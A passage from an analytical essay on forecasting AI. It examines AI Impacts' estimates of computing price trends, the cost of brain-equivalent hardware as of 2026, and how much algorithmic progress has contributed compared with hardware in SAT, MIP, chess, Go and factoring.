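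Some of the disagreement comes from which chips people count. AI Impacts followed the best value available at each moment. When Epoch AI similarly counted only the chips with the most FLOPS per dollar in each month, its estimate of the time for a tenfold gain rose from 8.2 to 9.8 years, closer to the 12.5 years AI Impacts had found from launch prices. The best value at single precision is often a gaming card, such as AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX in Epoch AI's 2023 data. These cards may not exchange data quickly enough to work together in the large groups that AI training needs.

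Chips used in machine learning improved faster, at 6.9 years per factor of ten, but that difference may not be real. Epoch AI had data on only 26 of these chips, and the uncertainty interval for the estimate ran from 5.1 to 10.4 years. Laboratories may also have bought better chips over time, which would make the trend steeper even if the chips on sale improved no faster than before.

It is also unclear whose price to use. In 2017 AI Impacts set aside Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for AI, because they seemed to deliver only 1.05 billion FLOPS per dollar, about a thirtieth of what the best graphics chips offered. That figure matches Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour for 180 trillion FLOPS, which comes to $170,820 over three years. In a reply to a reader who had raised the TPU's price, AI Impacts guessed that renting a TPU cost much more than Google paid for it.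 Using what Google pays its manufacturing partners, Epoch AI more recently estimated that a later version, the TPU v6e, delivered almost six times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's H100 in 2025. That price could benefit Google's own researchers but not outside customers.

All these trends use peak speeds, which a chip can't reach while it is waiting for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, improved by only 7.8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 31 years. This helps explain why communication on large machines got cheaper much more slowly than AI Impacts had forecast.

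### Which figure came closest?

According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 AI chip, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation. It is roughly 200 times as fast, adjusted for numerical precision, so it delivers about 37 times as much computation per dollar.

AI Impacts' 2015 rate of a tenfold gain every four years implies a gain of about 180-fold over those nine years. Its 2020 rates imply 63-fold for fused multiply-adds, 8-fold for half precision and 3.4-fold for single precision. The fused multiply-add figure came closest, even though it was based on the least data. It was somewhat too fast, probably because the arrival of Tensor Cores took up so much of its five-year period. The old 7.7-year figure for FLOPS implies a 15-fold gain, which is closer than most of the newer estimates. That may be luck, because Sandberg and Bostrom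 derived the figure from ordinary processors sold before 2008.

AI Impacts had suggested that half precision was only "catching up" as manufacturers gave it more space, and that the faster trend might not reflect fundamental progress, which was a reasonable reading in 2020. But developers can use whatever manufacturers put on the chip, so they benefited whether the gain came from smaller transistors or from giving up arithmetic that neural networks don't need. Someone who used the 17-year figure to estimate when brain-equivalent hardware would become cheap would have missed most of that gain.

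## When would hardware equal to a brain cost no more than a person?

To turn these estimates into a date, a forecaster multiplies the brain's computation by the price of computing and works out when falling prices will bring the result down to a person's wage. Grace did this in her April 2015 post. AI Impacts repeated the calculation in December 2017 with lower prices and a slower decline, and got a range of 2003 to 2058.

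### Five prices and five dates

Grace used a price of $10^-13 per FLOPS-hour, at which 10^15 FLOPS cost $100 an hour. This came from hardware priced at about $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS), spread over the 26,280 hours in three years. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) describes how the staff found the hardware price. They had benchmark results for six combinations of graphics chips and ordinary processors, which cost between $3.22 and $4.17 per GFLOPS. The Titan supercomputer cost $5.51 per GFLOPS.

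The table applies Grace's price to five estimates of the brain's computation. The first column of dates is hers and assumes that prices fall tenfold every four years. The second assumes that they fall tenfold only every twelve years from 2015.

| Estimate | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Reaches $100 an hour (4-year rate) | Reaches $100 an hour (12-year rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 | 2009 |
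| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2051 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2099 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2135 |

For example, the spiking neural network cost a thousand times as much as a person paid $100 an hour. To match that person, its cost would have to fall tenfold three times, which would take 12 years at the faster rate and 36 at the slower one.

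Grace's dates for the three emulations (the last three rows) lie between two sets of dates that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008 for when $1 million would buy enough hardware. Extrapolating from supercomputers gave them 2019 to 2044, and extrapolating from ordinary computers gave 2042 to 2087.

Grace (2017) tentatively reported the slower rate in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*. Using that rate changes the date little under Kurzweil's estimate, but it moves the date for the most detailed emulation from the middle of this century into the next one.

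The starting price was also doubtful. AI Impacts' later data on graphics chips implies that a GFLOPS cost about 5 cents in 2015, a sixtieth of the $3 Grace had assumed. At that price, Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOPS already cost $19 an hour instead of $1,000. The two prices per GFLOPS are not quite comparable, because Grace's came from benchmark tests and the later one from peak speeds, which AI Impacts thought could be up to ten times too high. But the staff did not think differences in measurement could explain so large a gap, and they never found the cause. A sixtyfold error in the price moves every date by 7 years at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

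### How much would anyone pay?

Grace's date for Moravec's estimate was 2009, but Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s. They disagreed about what people would pay for a machine that could do a person's work, though they roughly agreed about the price of computing, since Moravec's trend implied about $1 per GFLOPS in 2015.

Moravec's graph showed how much computing $1,000 would buy. Grace thought someone would build an AI by the time it cost $1 million, because a computer doing work worth $50 an hour would earn more than that if it ran for three years. At her rate of price decline, accepting a price a thousand times higher moves the date twelve years earlier.

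Moravec argued that nobody would use a "rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Scientists needed such machines for physical simulations, which had no cheaper substitute. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, at about $1,000 for a "brain".

Grace replied that a $1,000 brain would be an extraordinary bargain. If it worked 40 hours a week for three years, it would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. The other costs of doing a job would be far too small to make up the difference. She added that she did not understand his position well.

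His threshold makes more sense as a guess about research budgets. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he had imagined an Apollo-scale effort that would spend a few billion dollars connecting a million chips. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would fund it, and he hoped for a supercomputer instead. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he began forecasting when a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough, and later a $1,000 one. AI researchers had meanwhile spent decades on 1 MIPS machines. He had good reason to expect them to get only cheap hardware.

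But Grace had the better argument about economics, because an employer does not need a machine to be a hundred times cheaper than a worker before it is worth buying. Customers have since been willing to pay far more than Moravec assumed they would. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price of one NVIDIA H100 chip at $3.92 an hour in November 2026, or about $103,000 for three years of continuous use.

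### The cost of memory

AI Impacts (2015) also put the amount of information a brain stores at 10 to 100 terabytes, which the writer Forrest Wickman had reported as the general view among computational neuroscientists. The reasoning is that 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, storing one byte per connection, would hold 100 terabytes. Moravec had reached the same total in the same way. AI Impacts' own count of synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes, but the staff kept the neuroscientists' range because they could not tell what assumptions it was based on.

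*Cost of human-level information storage* (AI Impacts, 2015) estimates that enough storage for a brain cost $300 to $3,000, at $30 a terabyte. Spread over five years, that is at most seven cents an hour, less than 1/70,000 of what AI Impacts thought it would cost to match the brain's communication.

That is the price of secondary memory, such as hard disks, which holds a lot but is slow to read. A program that uses its connections every second needs most of them in faster memory. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius charged $0.0045 an hour for each gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) of ordinary working memory from October 2026. At that price, 10 to 100 terabytes would cost $42 to $420 an hour. Renting costs more than buying, but memory could still use up a large part of a $100 budget. The cost of memory looks negligible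 in AI Impacts' figure only because the figure leaves out speed.

The cost of hardware equal to a brain depends mostly on whichever requirement is hardest to meet: computation, communication or memory. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) explains that a machine bought for its communication also provides computation. For example, a supercomputer that cost $4,700 an hour would match the low estimate of the brain's communication and also supply about 10^16 FLOPS. Bought separately, that much computation would have cost around $700 an hour, so adding the two prices would count part of the machine twice.

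### The formula of December 2017

In AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), the staff combined the inputs in one formula:

T = log_R(H/C)

T is the number of years until hardware reaches the human level. H is the number of FLOPS per dollar that hardware must deliver to compete with a person, C is the number it delivers now, and R is the factor by which that number grows each year. H/C is the factor by which hardware must still improve, and the logarithm converts it into years of growth.

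| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.4 × 10^10 | 13 × 10^10 | 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS for $2.6 million |
| C | 0.3 × 10^9 | 30 × 10^9 | $3 to $0.03 per GFLOPS |
| R | 1.16 | 1.78 | Tenfold growth in 16 years or in 4 |

The $2.6 million is the cost of paying a person $100 an hour for every hour of three years, the assumed life of the hardware. This assumes the hardware is used continuously. If it were used only 40 hours a week, it would have to cost about a quarter as much to compete, which would add between 2.5 and 10 years to the estimate, depending on R.

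The range for C covers a factor of 100 because AI Impacts' staff could not explain why their old and new prices differed. A 2017 revision of *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) put the best graphics chips at 3 cents per GFLOPS but kept $3 as an upper limit in case the new figure was wrong. (The hourly prices on the same page are ten times too low, but the formula does not use them.) The slow end of R comes from the recent trend in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), and the fast end comes from the older four-year rate.

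The earliest date combines the lowest H with the highest C:

T = log_1.16(0.4 × 10^10 / 30 × 10^9) = log_1.16(0.13) = −14 years

The latest combines the highest H with the lowest C:

T = log_1.16(13 × 10^10 / 0.3 × 10^9) = log_1.16(433) = 41 years

Both calculations use the slow rate, because slow growth puts the crossing further away whether it lies in the past or the future. With R at 1.78, the same gaps give a range from about 3.5 years before 2017 to 10.5 years after. The 2003 date is particularly doubtful because it assumes prices were already falling slowly at a time when AI Impacts believed they were falling fast.

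AI Impacts warned that the width of the range did not necessarily mean much, since the intervals were vague. The staff then repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. T ran from −14 to 22 years with the same estimates of the brain, and from −31 to 99 years with a much wider set. Weighting the narrower set at 60% and the wider one at 40%, they estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. They said they were not confident in these numbers.

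They concluded that the period when human-level hardware was most likely to arrive had already begun. They took this as some evidence against the view that hardware matters much more than software, but thought it made early AI more likely overall.

### One ratio carries much of the result

This formula's estimate of 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS for the brain assumes that brains have the same ratio of TEPS to FLOPS as the supercomputers, which may not be true. AI Impacts noted that the range does not include uncertainty about the method's reliability.

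Other estimates of the brain's computing power give very different answers. If 10^15 FLOPS is enough, as Carlsmith later thought more likely than not, H falls to 0.04 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar. That is only slightly above the lowest value of C, so hardware had almost certainly reached the human level by 2017. If a machine needs the 10^18 FLOPS of the spiking neural network, H rises to 38 × 10^10, and T ranges from 4 to 48 years. AI Impacts' wider set of estimates allows for some of this variation, but still gives 60% of the weight to the conversion.

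### Prices in 2026

A current graphics card gives a rough test. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion ticks a second. The card's peak speed at single precision is about 105 trillion FLOPS, with each core doing one fused multiply-add (two operations) per tick. NVIDIA also advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second. If that figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes the doubled speed from skipping zeros, dividing it by eight gives about 419 trillion FLOPS at half precision.

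The card launched at $1,999 in 2025, but by 2026 the cheapest one on sale at a large American retailer cost $4,799.99, according to Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800*.

| Precision | FLOPS per dollar at launch | FLOPS per dollar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 5.2 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^10 |
| Half | 21 × 10^10 | 8.7 × 10^10 |

AI Impacts' threshold was 0.4 to 13 × 10^10. All four figures are above the bottom of that range, but only the half-precision figure at the launch price is above the top. At single precision and its 2026 price, the card provides slightly less computing per dollar than the 3 × 10^10 AI Impacts had found for the best hardware in 2017. The RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's most powerful gaming card, and cheaper cards may offer better value. Still, in this comparison, much of the progress since 2017 depends on accepting lower precision.

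It also shows that hardware can cross the threshold and then fall back, which a formula with steady growth does not allow. Rents have risen too, although the average H100 rent in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the investor Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, and that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more than in January. Moravec's point that valuable machines have better uses has some force here, because anyone who wants to run an artificial worker must outbid everyone else who wants the chips.

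A rental price is closer than the price of a bare card to what a business would pay, because it includes the rest of the computer and its electricity. Sarı gives a median of $0.72 an hour for the RTX 5090. The H100 costs more but works better in large groups, and its peak speed is about 67 trillion FLOPS at single precision and 990 trillion at half precision. The table gives the hourly cost of 10^18 FLOPS and of 10^16 FLOPS, which is Kurzweil's estimate and the bottom of AI Impacts' range.

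| Chip and precision | 10^16 FLOPS | 10^18 FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, single | $69 | $6,900 |
| RTX 5090, half | $17 | $1,700 |
| H100, single | $590 | $59,000 |
| H100, half | $40 | $4,000 |

These are advertised prices, and customers often pay less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) implies that actual H100 rents in mid-October were about 30% below Sarı's figure.

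A business can therefore rent 10^16 FLOPS for less than a $100-an-hour person, unless it needs single precision on datacentre chips. Grace's date of 2019 for Kurzweil's estimate may have been too late, since graphics chips later turned out to have been so cheap. Her date of 2027 for the spiking neural network looks too early, because 10^18 FLOPS on rented RTX 5090s still cost 17 to 69 times too much. Even if prices fell tenfold every six years, closing that gap would take another 7 to 11 years.

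Moravec's prediction of a $1,000 "brain" in the 2020s was about right for the hardware, judged by his own estimate of the brain's computing power and given the uncertainty in converting his MIPS to FLOPS. At the 2026 price, $1,000 worth of RTX 5090 supplies 87 trillion FLOPS at half precision, nearly three times Grace's conversion of his estimate. At single precision it supplies 22 trillion, slightly less than the converted estimate.

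All these prices are based on the assumption that arithmetic limits the machine. Pricing the brain's communication directly gives much higher figures. At the H100's record speed of about 50 GTEPS, renting enough chips to match AI Impacts' estimate would cost $1,400 to $50,000 an hour. If the same estimate is converted to FLOPS, renting those at half precision costs $40 to $1,350 an hour. The prices differ because the H100 delivers about 0.05 GTEPS per TFLOPS at half precision, while the supercomputers behind AI Impacts' conversion delivered 1.9. Much of that gap comes from precision, because the supercomputers' FLOPS scores were for 64-bit arithmetic. If communication limits the brain, the higher prices apply, and hardware equal to a brain still costs more than a person.

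Memory could matter as much as computing speed. The 24 RTX 5090s that supply 10^16 FLOPS at half precision have 32 gigabytes each, or less than 0.8 terabytes in total. Storing 10 to 100 terabytes would take 313 to 3,125 of these cards, at $225 to $2,250 an hour. A machine may not need to store as much as a brain does to do a person's job, but if it does, cheap computation alone will not bring the hardware's cost down to a person's.

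The 2026 prices justify raising AI Impacts' 30% for someone who counts only arithmetic. Renting enough RTX 5090s for Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS now costs $2 to $7 an hour, so anyone who shares his view of the brain should think it more likely than not that hardware has passed the threshold. We can't tell from better price data whether his view is right. On the same card at the same precision, 10^18 FLOPS costs a thousand times as much per hour as 10^15, a far larger difference than the remaining uncertainty about rental prices.

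## How did algorithmic progress compare with hardware progress before deep learning?

If algorithms hardly improved, a forecaster could predict the date of human-level AI fairly well from hardware prices and an estimate of the computing it needs. Better algorithms bring the date forward by reducing the computing needed. Suppose AI needs a thousand times more computing than anyone can afford, and hardware gets ten times cheaper every 4 years. Hardware alone would close the gap in 12 years. If algorithms also reduced the computing needed, but half as fast (tenfold every 8 years), the gap would close in 8 years. If they improved as fast as hardware, it would close in 6.

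In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report written for MIRI the year before AI Impacts began, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware to progress in the areas she studied. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this estimate "with low confidence" and adds that the staff had not recently examined the topic carefully.

### Two kinds of problem on fixed hardware

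The cleanest way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new programs on the same computer. Grace had data from comparisons close to this for two of the six domains she studied.

The first is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether any combination of true-or-false choices meets a list of conditions, such as whether guests can be seated so that everyone has a place and certain guests never share a table. Programs that solve these problems compete every year or two. Grace compared the fastest times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. The organizers used the same processors in the first two years and somewhat newer ones in 2011, so hardware can explain only a little of the improvement.

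On average, the time needed fell by 35% in two years, or 19% a year. At that rate, a solver becomes ten times faster in about 11 years. The time fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that had taken less than a second. It fell by 12% a year for easier randomly generated problems and 29% for harder ones. Grace's summary gives a range of 5 to 15% a year, which is lower than most of the rates in her tables.

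The true rate may be even higher. Grace explained that her way of averaging gave too much weight to problems that someone happened to solve unusually quickly in the earlier year, and she left out problems that only the later solvers could finish. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, had collected examples of much larger speedups, including a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. But he picked his examples to show how fast the field was moving, and Grace could not tell what hardware he had used.

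The second domain is mixed integer programming (MIP), which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Robert Bixby, who helped develop the commercial solver CPLEX, tested versions released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. The solver's speed roughly doubled every year, or rose tenfold every 3.3 years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar rate, a doubling every 13 months over 21 years.

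Software and hardware improvements sped up mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers by similar amounts between the early 1990s and 2015. According to *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), better software made the solvers about 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and better hardware made them about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. Together, these gains amount to a speedup of around 450 billion times.

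### Chess, step by step

Most chess data combines the effects of hardware and software, because programmers enter new programs on new machines. To separate the two, Grace needed to know how quickly programs improved overall and how much of that improvement faster hardware alone would have produced.

Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. Grace found that the top program on a Swedish rating list gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. An older estimate put the gain at about 40 points a year since 1960.

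The value of faster hardware is harder to estimate. A chess program searches a branching tree of possible moves, and the computer chess authors Levy and Newborn estimated that it needs six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other at different depths, and found that an extra level was worth about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points. The benefit shrank above 2,000 points, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980. For programs of the 2000s, Grace cited gains of 30 to 60 points from doubling the number of processors and 60 points from doubling their speed, though she called the latter figure "forum folklore".

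Hardware's contribution in points a year is the number of points per doubling multiplied by the number of doublings a year. The table gives this figure for two rates of hardware progress, since Grace did not say which she had in mind. A tenfold gain every four years is 0.83 doublings a year. The percentages are the share of the 50-point annual gain left for algorithms.

| Points per doubling | Hardware improves tenfold every 4 years | Hardware doubles every 2 years |
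|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 points from hardware, 50% left | 15 points from hardware, 70% left |
| 60 | 50 points from hardware, nothing left | 30 points from hardware, 40% left |
| 77 | 64 points from hardware, nothing left | 39 points from hardware, 23% left |

Grace concluded that the data was "very noisy" but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. As the table shows, the data is also consistent with many other estimates of hardware's share.

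Grace had better evidence that algorithms contributed some of the progress. On equal hardware, the highest-rated program in 2013 was 256 points better than the best program of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. But nearly all of the gain came in one jump in 2008, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes as notable in otherwise regular progress, so these few years are a poor guide to the previous forty years. The Swedish list also moved to faster computers at about the time that a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could tell that some of the jump was due to software only because another rating list, which had not changed its hardware, also showed a jump.

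### Go, factoring, physics and machine learning

Grace grouped Go with chess as one domain. Strength in Go is usually measured by the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even, and programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace found that doubling a program's computing power added something like 100 Elo points, with smaller gains for stronger programs, and judged that hardware could account for around half of the progress. She did not convert stones into Elo points, so readers cannot check this estimate as they can for chess. Programmers also chose their own hardware and tended to bring more of it to important tournaments.

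Factoring a number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. The largest number factored with a general method grew by about 5.5 digits a year, while the amount of computing used to set these records grew ten-thousand-fold. Grace could not say how much of the progress came from hardware.

AI Impacts later revised this part of the report in *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017), which puts the rate at about 4.5 digits a year since 1970 and 6 digits a year between 1988 and 2009. The last record in that period, a 232-digit number, took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single processor. Because the price of computing had probably fallen at least as fast as the amount used had grown, AI Impacts thought the records roughly showed what people could factor for a fixed amount of money. But a fixed budget buys better hardware every year, so the records still combine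 hardware progress with algorithmic progress. Separating the two would require working out how much more computing each extra digit needs, which AI Impacts left for further research.

Progress has since slowed. *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 240-digit number in December 2019 and a 250-digit number in February 2020, so the record grew by 18 digits in just over ten years. Slower hardware progress may be one reason, and another may be that a contest that paid large prizes for factoring ended in 2007.

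Grace's evidence on physics simulations came from a 2004 report apparently meant to win support for such projects. A chart in it shows that software contributed about as much as hardware to the speed of fusion simulations. In another example, faster computers improved simulations of magnetic materials by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms contributed another seven.

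Machine learning is the domain closest to AI, but Grace did not separate the effects of hardware and algorithms there. Most of the data was about accuracy. For example, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences were between 60% and 77% accurate in 1989, 90% in 1992, and only about 93% in 2008. Grace called this "steeply diminishing progress", though she noted that an extra percentage point may be worth more when accuracy is already high. Going from 90% to 93%, for example, removes nearly a third of the remaining errors.

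Her report also contains an early account of deep learning. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Yann LeCun described how Geoffrey Hinton's team had won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, when everyone else had about 25%. LeCun wrote that the team used his own "good old" type of neural network with a few tricks, and he gave most of the credit to a very efficient program for running it on graphics chips. This is hard to classify as progress in either hardware or algorithms.

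### How good is the headline figure?

The table compares algorithmic progress with hardware progress in each domain, with separate rows for chess and Go. When Grace attributes half of all progress to hardware, algorithms contributed the other half, which is 100% as much as hardware. For SAT and MIP, the table compares algorithmic progress with hardware that improves tenfold every four years.

| Domain | How hardware was separated | Algorithmic gain as a share of the hardware gain |
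|---|---|---|
| SAT | Nearly the same computers | About 35% |
| Chess | Estimated effect of faster computers | About 100%, very uncertain |
| Go | Estimated effect of faster computers | About 100%, very uncertain |
| Factoring | Not separated | Unknown |
| Physics simulation | Chart in a report seeking support | About 100% |
| MIP | Apparently the same computer | About 120% |
| Machine learning | Not separated | Unknown |

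The range of 50 to 100% is therefore a rough judgement based on four domains, not an average. Ratings, digits, running times and percentages are hard to average meaningfully.

The choice of domains probably made algorithms look better than they typically are. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought the choice depended largely on which data was easiest to get, as a starting point. MIP attracted attention partly because it had improved so much, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* describes it as the related domain with the most measured progress in that period. Grace herself warned about this, and recommended relying more on competitions than on examples that people choose after seeing the results. She also suspected that easily measured qualities improve faster than vaguer ones. By her standard, the SAT competitions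 are her best evidence, and they give the lowest figure in the table.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, dealt with the selection problem by going through 57 textbooks and collecting every kind of problem their authors considered important. This gave them 113 families of algorithms. For each family, they worked out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and how much subsequent discoveries reduced that number.

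The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the size of the problem. For example, a basic method of sorting a list compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better method takes about n × log n steps. For a million items, the better method takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer. For ten items, it saves only about two thirds of the work.

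| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Typical (median) improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. Few were near the average. The median family kept up with hardware only on problems with more than a trillion items, so Grace's range looks too high for a typical algorithm on a problem of ordinary size.

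This is a better sample than six convenient domains, but it measures something narrower. Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which rules out neural networks, and they counted steps in the worst case. Practical programs can improve enormously even if their worst case stays the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress of MIP solvers to decades of small improvements in many components rather than any single technique. The textbook figures would miss most of that progress. They are good evidence that rates of improvement vary widely, but they don't provide a usable rate for AI.

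### Does better hardware lead to better algorithms?

The economist Robin Hanson read an early draft of Grace's report and was struck by how closely the two rates matched. Huge companies develop hardware through highly coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups working on their own problems. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), he considered several common causes. All digital technologies might improve quickly, or better software tools might help people design both chips and algorithms. He found it more plausible that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but need more computing to explore them, so better hardware lets them try more ideas and find some that work.

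A few days later he also suggested that people may already know of better algorithms that are not worth using on small computers, because they take a lot of work to set up and help only on large problems. Programmers would switch to them as computers grow. In both explanations, algorithmic progress depends on hardware, but researchers need the hardware to find the algorithm in the first and to run it in the second.

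*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a version of the solver CPLEX that ran almost ten times as fast as the one before, largely because its developers had added techniques called cutting planes, including one from the 1950s. A chart of the solver's progress labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The speedup did not come from faster hardware, but it is unclear why the 1950s technique had not been added sooner. Developers might have lacked the computing power, or nobody might have implemented it well.

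### New programs on old computers

If new algorithms need modern hardware to run, they should lose most of their advantage on an old computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested this with a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both machines, with a limit of 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved.

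| | Best old solver | Best new solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

The new solvers did better than the old ones even on the old computer, so some of their ideas would have helped in 1999. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone allowed the best old solver to finish 20 more problems, and the new software alone added 33, but together they added 122. The new solvers benefited much more from the new computer than the old ones did, as Hanson's second explanation would predict. The size of this effect depends partly on how hard the problems were, and the researchers chose a set that modern solvers on modern machines could solve nearly all of.

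Chess enthusiasts have done similar experiments. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports on one that imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a program released in 2016, could examine. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov, but Stockfish 8 played at his level with about as much computing as a 486 home computer from 1994. The experimenter kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for such an old machine. The newer software needed at most two to three orders of magnitude less computing than the ordinary chess programs of earlier years, and this advantage shrank on the slowest machines.

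In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that convincingly answered the question. The experiments require running an old program on a new computer, which turned out to be difficult. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a match in which Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which left no way to calculate how far behind it was.

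A comparison over eight years worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, a good home processor became about eight times as fast at running the program. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. The faster hardware would have closed 30 to 50% of the gap in rating points, depending on the rating list. These were all fast games, and Stockfish may have improved unusually quickly.

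*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives more credit to hardware, attributing 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. That would make everything else, including algorithms, 6 to 104% as important as hardware. But when computing and algorithms both improve steadily over the same years, a statistical comparison can easily attribute the gains from one to the other. Experiments that change software and hardware separately are more reliable, where they exist.

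None of these experiments can test Hanson's first explanation, because a program that runs well on a 1994 computer may still have been developed using millions of test games on modern computers.

### What happened when hardware slowed down?

Hanson suggested a test of the first explanation. If researchers need better hardware to find better algorithms, algorithmic progress should slow when hardware progress does. He expected this to happen first for algorithms that run one step at a time, because single-processor speed was already improving more slowly.

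The best data comes from Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022). *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* found that hardware had become about 20 times faster for these problems. The algorithms had improved about 9-fold for linear programming, which has no whole-number requirement, and about 50-fold for MIP. In orders of magnitude, the algorithmic gains were 73% and 131% as large as the hardware gain, close to Grace's range.

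Hardware and algorithms both seem to have slowed by a factor of three or four, as Hanson predicted. A 20-fold hardware gain in two decades is a tenfold gain every 15 years, compared with every four years in AI Impacts' earlier estimate. A 50-fold algorithmic gain over the same period is a doubling in the speed of MIP algorithms every three and a half years, compared with every year in Grace's data.

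However, the two sets of MIP figures come from different problems and methods. Koch and colleagues warned that their averages vary a great deal and considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, because modern solvers take only seconds on many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the same study as evidence that algorithms kept advancing rapidly while hardware stalled, which would count against Hanson.

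The textbook algorithms fit Hanson's explanation badly. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade they describe, yet computing became cheaper much faster after 1980 than it had in the 1970s. People can often prove that a textbook algorithm needs fewer steps without running it, so slow hardware is less of an obstacle. Developers of chess programs and MIP solvers find out what works by testing, so hardware is more likely to hold them back. Machine learning researchers also depend on experiments, which makes Hanson's explanation more plausible for AI than for algorithms in general.

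A forecaster who accepts it cannot rely on algorithms to make up for slower hardware. Suppose again that AI needs a thousand times more computing than anyone can afford, but that hardware now improves tenfold only every 12 years. If algorithms still improve tenfold every 4 years, the two together close the gap in 9 years. If algorithms slow to the same rate as hardware, closing it takes 18 years.

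## Did that comparison hold for neural networks?

Grace's estimate that algorithms contribute 50 to 100% as much as hardware is based on data that ends in 2013, and she had not separated the two contributions for machine learning. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2017 that it had not updated her figures and that machine learning seemed to have progressed faster since. Several groups have now estimated how quickly neural networks became more efficient, with results ranging from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year. Whether the comparison held depends on which estimate is right and on what counts as hardware progress.

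### The same performance from less training

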